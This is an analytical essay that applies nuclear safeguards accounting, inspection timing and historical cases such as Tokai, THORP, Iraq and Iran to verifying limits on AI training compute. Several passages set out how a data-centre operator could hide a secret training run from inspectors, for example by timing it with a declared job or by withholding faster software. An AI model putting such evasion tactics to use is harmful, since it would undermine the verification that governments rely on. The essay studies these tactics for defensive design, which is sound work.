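A zero-knowledge proof might avoid the rerun by proving cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the data. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue for using such proofs on the most advanced models. *OVIG* describes current systems as too costly for routine training of large models, and Cankaya treats them as a fallback until they mature.

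Some operators may refuse to hand over a selected segment, to protect a secret or to hide a violation. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when an operator refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Otherwise, an operator could withhold exactly the segments that would fail. But this rule also means that an honest company has to be confident that the checking facility is secure before it signs up.

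### Work that is missing from the records

If the operator never recorded a job, none of its segments are on the inspector's list, so the inspector can't select one. The inspector could successfully rerun all 190,000 segments and still not know what happened in the 6 million unaccounted chip-hours. Only the balance shows that those hours exist. But the balance can't reveal that a recorded job was falsely described, because it has already counted that job's hours as accounted for.

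The amounts of computing that the two tests could miss must also stay below the limit when added together. If a sample of 62 segments turns up no false records, almost 6.9 million chip-hours of work could still be falsely described, at 90 per cent confidence. The balance could miss another 6 million. Together these would be enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the limit of 10^25, although neither amount alone reaches it. To bring the total below the limit, the inspector would need a sample that could miss no more than about 0.9 million chip-hours of falsely described work, which takes 463 segments.

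Those extra reruns are feasible, but they only help if the figure of 6 million chip-hours is accurate. Its standard deviation is about 9.5 million chip-hours, which is larger than the whole forbidden run. More successful reruns won't remove the part of that uncertainty that comes from misjudging how efficiently a genuine job could have run. At the example site, the inspector would therefore do better to improve the balance than to take a larger sample.

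Other evidence could cover the unrecorded hours. One option is to wipe the servers' memory, but this looks slow. In *Memory Wipes*, written for Amodo Design, samdorey estimates that wiping one current server unit would take about 43 minutes for its working memory alone and more than 24 hours with its drives included. A weekly wipe that included the drives would take up about a seventh of the data centre's time.

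Continuously measuring a chip's electric current may be more practical, and it works whether or not the operator has recorded a job. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an AI chip while it was idle, training or running inference. A detector fitted only to data from the permitted activities, idling and inference, flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows in which the chip was training, including training disguised in five ways.

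The detector still depends on an honest example of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the operator trained a model while the example was recorded, the detector could miss later training. An inspector might avoid this by recording the current while rerunning sampled segments on trusted chips, if those chips behave enough like the operator's. The method is also best suited to a site where all training is forbidden. The example site trains models legitimately, so the inspector would have to distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, and both may draw much the same current.

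## How soon a violation must be found

The IAEA aims for timely detection. An inspector who proves in December that plutonium left a plant in January may be too late to prevent a bomb. The agency therefore plans its inspections around the time a state would need to turn diverted material into parts for a weapon. An inspector of computing needs a similar estimate for AI models.

### Conversion time and detection time

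The IAEA defines conversion time as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. In its estimates, the IAEA assumes that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the process with substitute materials, and has built the rest of the device. The estimates exclude transport and final assembly.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
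|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as plutonium oxide | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either material in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3 to 12 months |

Detection time is the time inspectors have to detect a step towards a weapon, such as the period between the diversion of material and the completion of the weapon's metal parts. It helps the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decide how often inspectors should visit. An older edition of the IAEA's glossary, which Cochran quotes, set goals of one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The agency could allow longer in a state where it had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

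Cochran considers the shortest conversion time, 7 to 10 days, reasonable because he estimates that Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He finds the one-month goal puzzling because it is longer than the conversion time for metal but too short for diplomacy to stop a weapon. He adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals required because resources were limited and member states resisted.

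Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, writes in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting* (2017) that in 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals at 85 per cent of the facilities with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and partly met them at another 7 per cent. A missed goal was not evidence of diversion, and the agency gave more weight to its goal for the quantity of material. By 2015, its annual report on safeguards no longer included such results.

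### Sudden and slow diversion

Abrupt diversion is the removal of a significant quantity in a single action, such as carrying off 8 kg of plutonium in four 2 kg cans in one night. Protracted diversion is a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity over a balance period. For example, taking 22 grams a day from a process line also yields about 8 kg in a year.

A yearly balance might reveal either loss, but only at the end of the year. To find the missing cans sooner, inspectors can check the stock in the middle of a balance period, which the IAEA calls an interim inventory verification. This check is unlikely to reveal the loss of 22 grams a day, because the amount missing from any one vessel could be smaller than the measurement error.

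Near-real-time accountancy lets inspectors draw up balances far more often. The operator keeps detailed, current records of the material and shares them with the IAEA almost as soon as they change. Richet, Norman and colleagues report in *25 years of NRTA as an IAEA Safeguards tool* that the agency introduced the method in the mid-1990s, mainly at Japanese plants making mixed uranium and plutonium fuel. It later developed versions for the reprocessing plants at Tokai and Rokkasho.

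Frequent balances should be easier for computing, because a data centre has no vessels to clean out. Auditors can get the available and idle hours for any day from the chip register and the meters. Verifying the declared work takes longer. Rerunning the 62 sampled segments from the earlier example takes 90 days with 29 chips, and finishing within a day would require about 2,600. Jobs still running at midnight are a smaller difficulty. The operator has to estimate how much of each job belongs to each day, much as a plant operator estimates the plutonium still in the pipes.

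### What corresponds to conversion time

A state that diverts plutonium oxide still needs weeks of work before it can use the material in a weapon. A secret training run, by contrast, builds the model as it uses chip-hours, so the model is finished when the run ends. An inspector who wants to prevent the model's completion has only the length of the run to detect and stop it.

How soon a violation must be found depends on the number of chips and on whether the violator trains a model from scratch or adapts an existing one. The table uses the example site's chips, each of which completes 1.44 × 10^18 operations per hour. The second row assumes, as before, that adapting an existing model takes 1 per cent of the computing needed to train one from scratch.

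| Secret work | On 100,000 chips | On 10,000 chips | On 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model with 10^25 operations | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| Adapting an existing model with 10^23 operations | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days |

Like the IAEA's estimates, these figures assume that everything else (here, the data and the code) is ready. In practice, a developer might spend weeks testing and refining the finished model. An inspector can't count on that delay, because the developer could do much of the preparation on smaller models beforehand.

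Copying the model adds very little time. A 140-gigabyte model takes about two minutes to pass through a 10-gigabit-per-second link. With all outgoing traffic limited to one megabit per second, the copy would take 13 days, which is longer than the conversion time for plutonium metal. A slow link would therefore give the inspector some time to find the violation before the model could be used elsewhere, but the operator could start using it inside the data centre at once.

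If the violation is using a forbidden model, the harm may happen while the chips are working or seconds later. In that case, there is no equivalent of conversion time.

The IAEA's reason for accepting longer detection times in some states is also weaker for computing. A state that has stolen irradiated fuel needs a plant to extract the plutonium, so the IAEA can take longer to detect the theft if it is confident that the state has no hidden plants. A finished 140-gigabyte model can run on a few chips, which are much easier to hide than a reprocessing plant.

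### Runs that a quarterly balance finds too late

Suppose the inspector closes a balance every 90 days, with the same 5 per cent error in the verified work and 5 per cent false-alarm probability as before. An operator starts a secret run of 10^25 operations on the first day of the quarter.

| Chips used | Run finishes | First balance closes | Chance of an alarm at that balance |
|---|---|---|---|
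| 100,000 | Day 3 | 87 days after the run | 18% |
| 10,000 | Day 29 | 61 days after the run | 18% |
| 1,000 | Day 289 | 199 days before the end of the run | 8% |

The two faster runs finish long before anyone checks the quarterly balance. The slowest run lasts through three balances, but each is short by only 2.16 million chip-hours. That is less than a quarter of the standard deviation of 9.5 million, so the balance is too imprecise to detect the run.

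A run of this size needs 6.9 million chip-hours. With more than about 3,200 chips, an operator can start and finish it between two quarterly balances. Monthly balances raise the threshold to about 9,600 chips, and weekly balances raise it to about 41,000. With daily balances, even a run on all 100,000 chips would span at least two balances.

Inspectors could also check at random times. The IAEA calculates the chance that such a check coincides with a violation from how often checks occur and how long the evidence lasts. If an inspector examined the running jobs at random moments, on average once every 30 days, the chance of a check during the three-day run would be about 9 per cent. The chance would be about 62 per cent for the 29-day run, and a check during the 289-day run would be almost certain. The inspector would still have to recognise the secret job.

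### Tests for a series of balances

Nuclear accountants have several tests that examine a growing series of balances rather than a single balance. The simplest compares cumulative MUF, the running total over successive periods, with a threshold. This may reveal small losses that look like measurement error in any one period.

Successive balances are not independent, because each shares an inventory with the next. If the operator overestimates that inventory, the first MUF is too low and the next is too high. A badly calibrated scale also distorts every balance in the same direction. Accountants can remove these connections by predicting each MUF from the earlier ones and testing only the difference:

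Standardised residual = (MUF − MUF predicted from earlier balances) ÷ standard deviation of that difference

If nothing is missing and the error estimates are right, the residuals vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. According to Sandia National Laboratories, this has the advantage that the alarm threshold depends only on the number of balances, not on how the errors at a particular plant are related.

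Page's test looks for a run of high results. As Sandia National Laboratories' *Page's trend test* explains, it keeps a running total that can never fall below zero:

New total = old total + latest residual − k, or zero if that is negative

The test raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold, h. Subtracting k each time keeps small random variations from building up. Sandia suggests setting k to half the loss that the test should detect, measured in standard deviations. A small k is better for detecting slow losses and a large k for sudden ones, so accountants sometimes run two versions together.

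Suppose k is 0.5, h is 4, and an inspector's first six weekly residuals for a data centre are 0.3, 1.2, 1.5, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.6. The totals are 0, 0.7, 1.7, 2.2, 3.1 and 4.2, so the test raises an alarm in the sixth week. None of the six residuals exceeds the single-period threshold of 1.645. At an honest site, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 340 weekly balances, or once every six and a half years.

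All these ideas date from the 1980s or earlier, but *Open-Source Software for Material Accountancy Analysis* (Shoman and Moosir, 2023) describes Page's test on standardised residuals as still widely used.

### Faster detection can weaken the test

*Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985) describes a conflict between the two aims of safeguards. The inspector has the best chance of detecting a loss by testing as late as possible, but needs to test often to detect it soon.

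If a thief spreads the theft of a fixed amount of material over several periods in the way that is hardest to detect, the inspector does best to add up all the balances and test the total once, at the end. Testing along the way somewhat reduces the chance of detecting the theft, because the inspector has to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among several tests and therefore set a higher threshold for each.

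The smallest example covers two periods, in which a thief takes about 20 kg of plutonium in total. A single test of the total at the end has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the loss. Testing the residuals after each period has an 88 per cent chance if the thief takes half in each period, but more than 99 per cent if the thief takes everything in the second. Both methods have a total false-alarm probability of 5 per cent.

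The differences are much greater in their model of a large reprocessing plant, which closes 60 balances, one every five operating days.

| Test | 50 kg taken evenly over all 60 periods | 50 kg taken in two blocks of six periods | 500 kg taken evenly over all 60 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative MUF | 9% | 6–9% | 90% |
| Page's test on the residuals | 5% | More than 99% | 26% |

Page's test on the residuals detects the two sudden losses almost every time. But when 50 kg is taken evenly, the chance of an alarm is 5 per cent, no better than the false-alarm rate. A loss of the same amount in every period from the start looks just like the effect of a badly calibrated scale, so the prediction includes most of it as an expected error, and the test subtracts it.

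Avenhaus and colleagues found no test that was best for every pattern. They suggest combining a test based on cumulative MUF with one based on residuals, and dividing the permitted false alarms between them. They advise against running every available test, because that would produce too many false alarms.

### Why a persistent error does not average out

In the same model, the standard deviation of a single balance is 4 kg. If the errors in the 60 balances were independent, the standard deviation of the total would be 4 × √60, or 31 kg. The published detection probabilities imply a standard deviation of about 155 kg. The total is more uncertain because nobody recalibrates the instruments in this example, so their systematic errors add up from one balance to the next.

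Recalibration limits this build-up, and *MPACT Safeguards Modeling* (Shoman, Honnold and colleagues, 2025) describes software that can now simulate its effect. For computing, the closest equivalent would be to re-estimate how efficiently the declared jobs could have run. But if the inspector used the same method and reference chips each time, the new estimate would probably contain the old error.

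At the example site, the inspector verifies an average of 2.1 million chip-hours of work a day. An error of 5 per cent is about 106,000 chip-hours. Over 90 days, the standard deviation of the total is:

- 106,000 × √90, or 1 million chip-hours, if each day's error is independent;
- 106,000 × 90, or 9.5 million chip-hours, if every day has the same error.

Over the quarter, the smallest loss the inspector could reliably detect is 3.3 million chip-hours if the daily errors are independent and 31 million if they are the same every day. The secret run takes 6.9 million chip-hours, so daily balances would make it easy to detect only if the errors were independent. But an inspector who misjudges the efficiency of a training job that lasts for months makes the same error every day.

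Tests on residuals can detect secret work despite a constant error if the work starts suddenly. Suppose the inspector has several weeks of balances from a period with no secret work, and the results vary randomly by 1 per cent of the verified work, or 21,000 chip-hours a day. A secret run on 10,000 chips adds 240,000 unaccounted chip-hours a day, more than eleven times that variation, and would stand out in the first daily balance. A run on 1,000 chips adds 24,000, which Page's test could detect in a week or two.

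This relies on the site's ordinary work staying much the same. A new batch at a reprocessing plant doesn't change the scales, but each new computing job may run at a different efficiency, and the inspector may misjudge it by a different amount each time. The start of an honest job could then look like the start of a secret one.

An operator could exploit this by starting secret work on the same day as a large declared job. Starting before the first balance would work even better for the operator, because the inspector would have no honest period for comparison. An operator with secretly faster software could also wait until the day the secret run starts to use it, so that no jump appears.

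### How many false alarms to expect

Testing more often also produces more false alarms. If an inspector tests 100 honest sites every month and each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the expected number is 100 × 12 × 0.01, or 12 a year. At 5 per cent it would be 60. Daily tests at 1 per cent would produce an average of one a day, or 365 a year.

To keep the total at 12 false alarms with daily tests, the inspector would have to reduce each test's false-alarm probability to about 0.03 per cent. That raises the alarm threshold from 2.3 to 3.4 standard deviations, and the smallest loss that a single test can reliably detect from 4 to about 5 standard deviations. A daily balance would usually still be better than a monthly one at finding a large sudden loss, because it covers much less work.

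The 12 alarms may not be spread evenly across sites. If the errors were independent, each site would have about an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. But if the inspector misjudges the same site's efficiency every month, that site may fail repeatedly while most of the others never do, so repeated alarms aren't independent evidence of cheating.

If an inspector keeps testing indefinitely, the chance of a false alarm usually approaches certainty. Avenhaus and colleagues note that the inspector then needs a different measure, such as the average time until a false alarm. They add that the safeguards authority has to state at regular intervals whether anything is missing, which is hard to combine with a test that never ends.

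Each alarm also takes time to investigate. According to Heinonen, the IAEA's timeliness criteria in 2000 limited the time for resolving anomalies as well as the intervals between inspections. If an investigation at a data centre took two weeks, about half of a 29-day run would be over before the inspector could confirm the violation, even if the alarm came on the first day.

### Live meters and later audits

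Some IAEA instruments already run continuously without an inspector present. Alessandrello, Bertl and Mingrone (2021) describe software that can notify inspectors and plant operators in less than two hours that the instruments have collected the required data. Alessandrello, Ariciogullari and colleagues (2024), in *Near Real Time System (NRTS) for Safeguards Data Evaluation*, discuss the system for the underground spent fuel store that Finland is building near Olkiluoto. Quick checks are especially valuable there because the fuel would be very difficult to measure again once buried, a problem that inspectors of computing face with every job.

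Electricity meters at a data centre can show within minutes that chips are active, but not what they are doing. If an operator moves 10,000 chips from a declared job to a secret one, power use may hardly change. For a live check, the operator would have to declare each job as it starts and list the chips assigned to it. An inspector could then see almost at once if any other chips were active, though the operator could still declare the secret job under a false description.

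Exposing a false description usually takes an audit, and rerunning the sampled work could take days or weeks, by which time the model may be finished. The meters give faster readings, but these are easier to falsify. An inspector would probably need both, and the operator would have to commit to its live declarations in advance so that it can't revise them before the audit.

A live alarm is most useful if somebody can act on it. If the inspector detects the 29-day run on the tenth day and has the power to stop it, the operator will have completed about a third of the training. The unfinished model may still be worth something, and the operator could try to finish training it elsewhere, but that would take another 4.5 million chip-hours. For the three-day run on the whole site, even an alarm on the first day would leave only two days to decide whether to stop it. A board of governments could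 hardly meet in that time, so the agreement would need to specify in advance who may stop the chips.

### What late detection can still do

A government that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat, even if it would be caught months later. The IAEA assumes that deterrence can't really be quantified but should increase with the agency's ability to detect violations. Late detection deters less, however, because the violator can keep what it gained.

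Under the condition for deterrence given earlier, and leaving out false alarms, a penalty twice as large as the gain from a secret model deters cheating if the chance of detection is above 33 per cent and detection comes early enough to prevent the gain. If detection comes after the operator has obtained the full benefit, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent. If the penalty only equals the gain, late detection can't make cheating a losing choice, even if it is certain.

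Diverted plutonium still exists when a diversion is discovered late, even if it has been made into bomb parts, so inspectors can try to find it and the state can be made to surrender it. Used chip-hours cannot be returned, and deleting a model in one data centre does not remove copies elsewhere. An agreement could require the violator to leave an equal number of chip-hours idle, but the operator would still have the model. For the run of 10^25 operations, the operator would have to switch off the whole example site for about three days.

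## What nuclear accounting has caught and missed

Inspectors have checked nuclear material accounts for half a century, which provides a record of how the method performs at real plants. Three well-known gaps in the accounts, two in Japan and one in Britain, each involved enough plutonium for several bombs. In each case the authorities concluded that nobody had taken it. The most damaging failure was in Iraq before 1991, where accounting for declared material did not reveal a secret weapons programme.

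### Plutonium dust in the glove boxes

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo, made reactor fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium powder. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operators noticed that a lot of powder was sticking to the equipment inside the glove boxes, the sealed chambers that keep plutonium away from workers. The operating company, PNC, and the Los Alamos laboratory developed an instrument to measure this stuck powder, known as hold-up, in place. According to Lyman, the instrument had an overall uncertainty of about 15 per cent.

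By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium. A 15 per cent uncertainty on 69 kg is about 10 kg, more than the significant quantity of 8 kg. Even if the missing plutonium was probably all in the glove boxes, the instrument couldn't rule out that 8 kg of it was somewhere else. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the boxes open and measure the plutonium directly, but PNC resisted.

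The dispute ended only after the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in May 1994. WISE's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) quotes a PNC spokesman as saying, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line." PNC shut the plant, recovered the powder and installed new glove boxes, at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg.

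The IAEA denied that anything had ever been missing. A British minister told the House of Lords that the agency's press release of 25 May 1994 had stressed that the plutonium was under full safeguards throughout (Hansard 1994). The agency did know roughly where the plutonium was, but Lyman complains that it couldn't measure the amount well enough to rule out a diversion, and he seems to be right on that point.

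The case also caused diplomatic problems. Inspectors were then pressing North Korea to account for its own plutonium. In an interview that the IAEA (1994) reproduced, a North Korean spokesman cited Tokai as proof that the agency was biased. Inspectors of AI computing would face the same charge if they gave one country's companies years to explain a gap and another's only weeks.

Tokai also held fuel scrap containing 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, much of it too contaminated to measure accurately from outside. Lyman gives measurement errors of 10 to 50 per cent, compared with the 4 per cent the IAEA expects. The agency asked PNC to purify the scrap chemically so that small samples would represent the whole, and in 1998 the two sides agreed on a five-year programme to make it more uniform. They could make old scrap easier to measure, but a data centre that adopts repeatable arithmetic can't apply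 it to jobs that have already finished.

### The 206 kilograms at the reprocessing plant

A separate plant at Tokai had been extracting plutonium from spent fuel since 1977. Reactor operators calculated how much plutonium the fuel contained, and the plant measured how much it received. In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that the plant's total was 206 kg short (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). That was nearly 3 per cent of the plutonium the plant had processed, or about 25 significant quantities.

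On 1 April the government reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman lists the explanations for the rest:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Discarded with highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed into americium | 29 kg |
| Left in the metal cladding of the fuel | 12 kg |
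| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste and cladding is hard to measure. The figures had also changed since January, when, according to Dawn's *Plutonium ‘missing’ at Japanese N-plant*, an official attributed 94 kg to the waste water.

The remaining 59 kg is about 0.8 per cent of the plutonium that had passed through the plant. The IAEA expects a measurement error of 1 per cent at such plants, so measurement error could plausibly explain the 59 kg. But that amount is also more than seven significant quantities, and the percentage doesn't show whether the plutonium was mismeasured or is actually missing.

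The IAEA had evidence besides the percentage. It said it remained confident that nobody had diverted material from the plant, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. In 1996 it had agreed with Japan to take random samples of liquid waste that the plant had moved to storage tanks in earlier years. The original measurements of that waste were inadequate, but the waste was still in the tanks. Physicists could also calculate how much plutonium should have decayed since 1977.

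### The leak at THORP

At the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield in north-west England, the accounts revealed a real loss, although nobody had stolen anything. The plant dissolved spent fuel in acid and sent the liquid to two accountancy tanks, which hung from the roof of a shielded room so that staff could weigh them. From 1996, operators stirred the tanks for longer, and when they were only partly full, to see whether this would make the accounting more accurate. According to *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), the extra movement eventually caused a feed pipe to break from metal fatigue.

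The leak probably began in the summer of 2004. US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) gives the sequence of missed warnings:

- In July and August 2004, the difference between the plutonium and uranium shipped and received was slightly outside its normal range. The accounting staff were not concerned.
- In November and February, samples from the floor of the room contained uranium. There is no evidence that anybody acted on them.
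- Around 15 January 2005, the pipe broke completely.
- In March, the accounts showed a large discrepancy, which staff took for a calculation error.
- In April, a second calculation confirmed it. On 20 April, a camera found about 83,000 litres of liquid on the floor.

The regulator later calculated that the liquid contained about 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. Earlier estimates were 19 tonnes and 190 kg. By either estimate, at least 20 significant quantities of plutonium had left the tanks.

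Accounting deserves some credit here, because the alarm meant to detect a leak had failed. The level gauge in the floor had produced more than 100 false alarms in nine months, and operators had investigated only two. When the liquid rose, the gauge read far too low. But a more sensitive statistical test would not have helped in August 2004, because the staff believed that a modern plant with welded pipes couldn't leak and so looked for mistakes in the paperwork.

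The company had also claimed that its accounting was faster than this. Lyman quotes a 2001 paper by officials of the company and of Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, which described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as fully operational. After the leak, the company's own review said its accounting system was not designed to track material in near real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. An inspector of computing would be wise to test such a system with a planned, secret shortfall before relying on it.

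The steel-lined room had contained all the liquid. By June 2005 the operators had pumped it back into tanks, so they could measure it again.

### Iraq's accounts gave no warning

Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly checked its declared nuclear material, much of which was reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. The IAEA found no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that Iraq had not declared and that routine inspections did not cover.

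This programme relied largely on uranium that had never entered the accounts. Removing that uranium could not create a shortfall, so more accurate scales would not have exposed the programme. For the same reason, compute accounting would miss a data centre that was not on an inspector's list.

Iraq also had a plan that accounting might have caught. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and quickly make a bomb, but the war interrupted the work. An inspector would have noticed that fuel was missing, though perhaps not until months after the operators removed it.

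Baker concludes that Iraq came close to developing nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this led governments to strengthen the system. INFCIRC/153 already entitled the IAEA to make sure that safeguards covered all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, but its inspectors had mostly confirmed what the state chose to declare.

### From correct declarations to complete ones

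A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it omits nothing it should contain. A balance mainly tests correctness. After Iraq, the IAEA set out to test completeness as well.

States normally had to send the design of a new plant at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since an early rule change, they have had to send it as soon as somebody decides to build.

In 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2, which was meant to take two years. The programme separated the measures the agency could already take from those that needed new legal powers. Inspectors could, for example, start wiping surfaces to collect particles in places they were already entitled to visit. The measures that needed new powers became the Model Additional Protocol, which the agency's Board of Governors approved in May 1997.

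A state that accepts the protocol must report more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at short notice, usually 24 hours, to check that the declaration is complete. They look for signs of activities that the material balance would have missed, rather than drawing up a balance there.

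The agency later developed the state-level concept, under which it plans inspections for a country as a whole instead of applying a fixed list of checks to each plant. Analysts identify how that country could obtain material for a bomb, and inspectors concentrate on the most plausible routes. A country with no reprocessing plant might get fewer checks on its spent fuel. Russia and some other states have objected that this approach gives too much weight to intelligence and political judgement, and could lead to unequal treatment.

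The protocol is voluntary. If a state has one in force, the IAEA can conclude, after a broader evaluation, that all of the state's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. Otherwise, it normally draws that conclusion only about the material the state has declared.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Iran shows what happens to good accounts when inspectors lose access. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The remaining 8 kg contained less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity. The whole stock contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities.

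The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of that month. In September the two sides agreed on how they might return, but Iran terminated the agreement on 20 November. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that in November 2026 inspectors had still not entered any of the bombed plants, and Iran had not said what had become of the uranium. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The agency said it could not conclude that there had been no diversion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

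Seals, cameras and regular visits normally give inspectors continuous evidence that material hasn't changed since it was last measured. If that evidence is interrupted, inspectors call it a loss of continuity of knowledge, and the last measurement is then weak evidence of the material's current state. Satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium, but not what they carried.

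Even the list of plants is incomplete. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Inspectors could still recover much of what they knew about the uranium. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says it probably survived the strikes of June 2025. If Iran presents 430 kg at the old enrichment level, inspectors can weigh and analyse it, and they will know that about 11 kg is missing. The work would be slow, especially if some of the gas were under rubble or had gone through centrifuges since the strikes.

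Centrifuges are harder to account for. In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that recorded its production of centrifuge parts. The IAEA (2025) states that it cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made and holds. Inspectors can count the centrifuges Iran shows them, but they have no reliable total to compare with that count. An account of AI chips would have the same problem if monitoring at the chip factories lapsed for a year.

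An account of computing would lose even more from a gap in inspections. Between 13 June 2025 and 19 November 2026, the example data centre with 100,000 chips could have supplied about 1.26 billion chip-hours, enough for about 180 training runs of 10^25 operations. If inspectors had been locked out for that long and then found every chip in its rack, they could restart the account from that day but could not work out how the chips had been used in the meantime.

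### How far a clean record supports optimism

Baker studied three kinds of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest widely used verification system for each had no known major failures. For non-proliferation, that system was ordinary safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol. The earlier, weaker system of safeguards without the protocol repeatedly missed undeclared plants, although in every such case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb.

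This is encouraging, since it shows that rival states have accepted intrusive inspection and that it has worked. But the sample is small. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations under each of the strongest systems. With three attempts, a system that catches only half of violations would still catch all three one time in eight. Other violations may also have gone undetected.

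States also choose whether to join the strongest inspection system, and a government planning to build a bomb has a reason to stay out or leave. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so anything the IAEA has missed there since would not count against the protocol's record. The IAEA says that until Iran applies the protocol again, the agency can't give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material. For AI, a clean record among countries that volunteered for inspection would similarly be weak evidence about those that refused.

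The record is also weaker evidence for accounting than for inspection in general. Of Baker's three kinds of system, only safeguards rely on a material balance. Arms limits rely on counting missiles and launchers, and test bans rely on sensors that detect shock waves and airborne particles. Even safeguards were strengthened mostly by searching for sites that the balance did not cover.

Time is the most important difference. INFCIRC/153 dates from 1972 and the Additional Protocol from 1997, so the weaker system operated for 25 years before governments agreed on its successor. The delay was tolerable because a secret bomb programme takes years, which leaves time to discover it. A secret training run on 10,000 chips could finish in 29 days. Baker's advice to start with an incomplete system and extend it later is politically sensible, but the failure that leads governments to extend it might be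 the event they wanted to prevent.

The designers of a system for AI, however, could apply the lesson of Iraq and look for undeclared sites from the beginning.

### Looking for data centres that nobody declared

Some of the measures developed after Iraq would transfer to computing fairly well.

| Measure | In nuclear safeguards | Possible counterpart for computing |
|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Design information as soon as a state decides to build | The location and planned power supply of each new data centre |
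| Reports on equipment | Makers of centrifuge parts and other special equipment | Makers of AI chips, memory and servers |
| Access at short notice | Buildings with no declared nuclear material | Factories and warehouses with unusually large power supplies |
| Environmental samples | Particles of uranium and plutonium | None, because computing leaves no particles |
| Satellite images | New buildings, tunnels and vehicles | Power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat |

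The search would work better for larger sites. At the example data centre's power use per chip, 10,000 chips and their supporting equipment would draw about 12 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 10,000 American homes. A grid operator would probably notice a new customer of that size, though an existing factory could hide the load. A site with 1,000 chips would need only 1.2 megawatts, but would take 289 days to finish a run of 10^25 operations.

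An operator can stop a computing job and delete it in minutes, so an inspection at 24 hours' notice would come too late to catch one. But the chips are hard to move. At 72 to a rack, as in some current designs, 10,000 chips fill about 140 racks, and satellites or cameras at the gate might record the lorries taking them away. The inspector would therefore look for the chips, because having 10,000 undeclared chips would be a violation whatever they had been used for.

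The most promising check on completeness may therefore be a worldwide balance of chips:

Unlocated chips = chips made − chips confirmed destroyed − chips found at declared sites

A chip register counts individual items, so the number missing should be zero, but inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip. Suppose factories have made 5 million chips of a controlled type and inspectors can locate or confirm the destruction of 99 per cent of them. The other 50,000 could finish a run of 10^25 operations in about six days. To leave no more than 2,000 chips unlocated, inspectors would need to account for 99.96 per cent. Chips sold before the register existed would make this harder, because their owners may have no reliable records.

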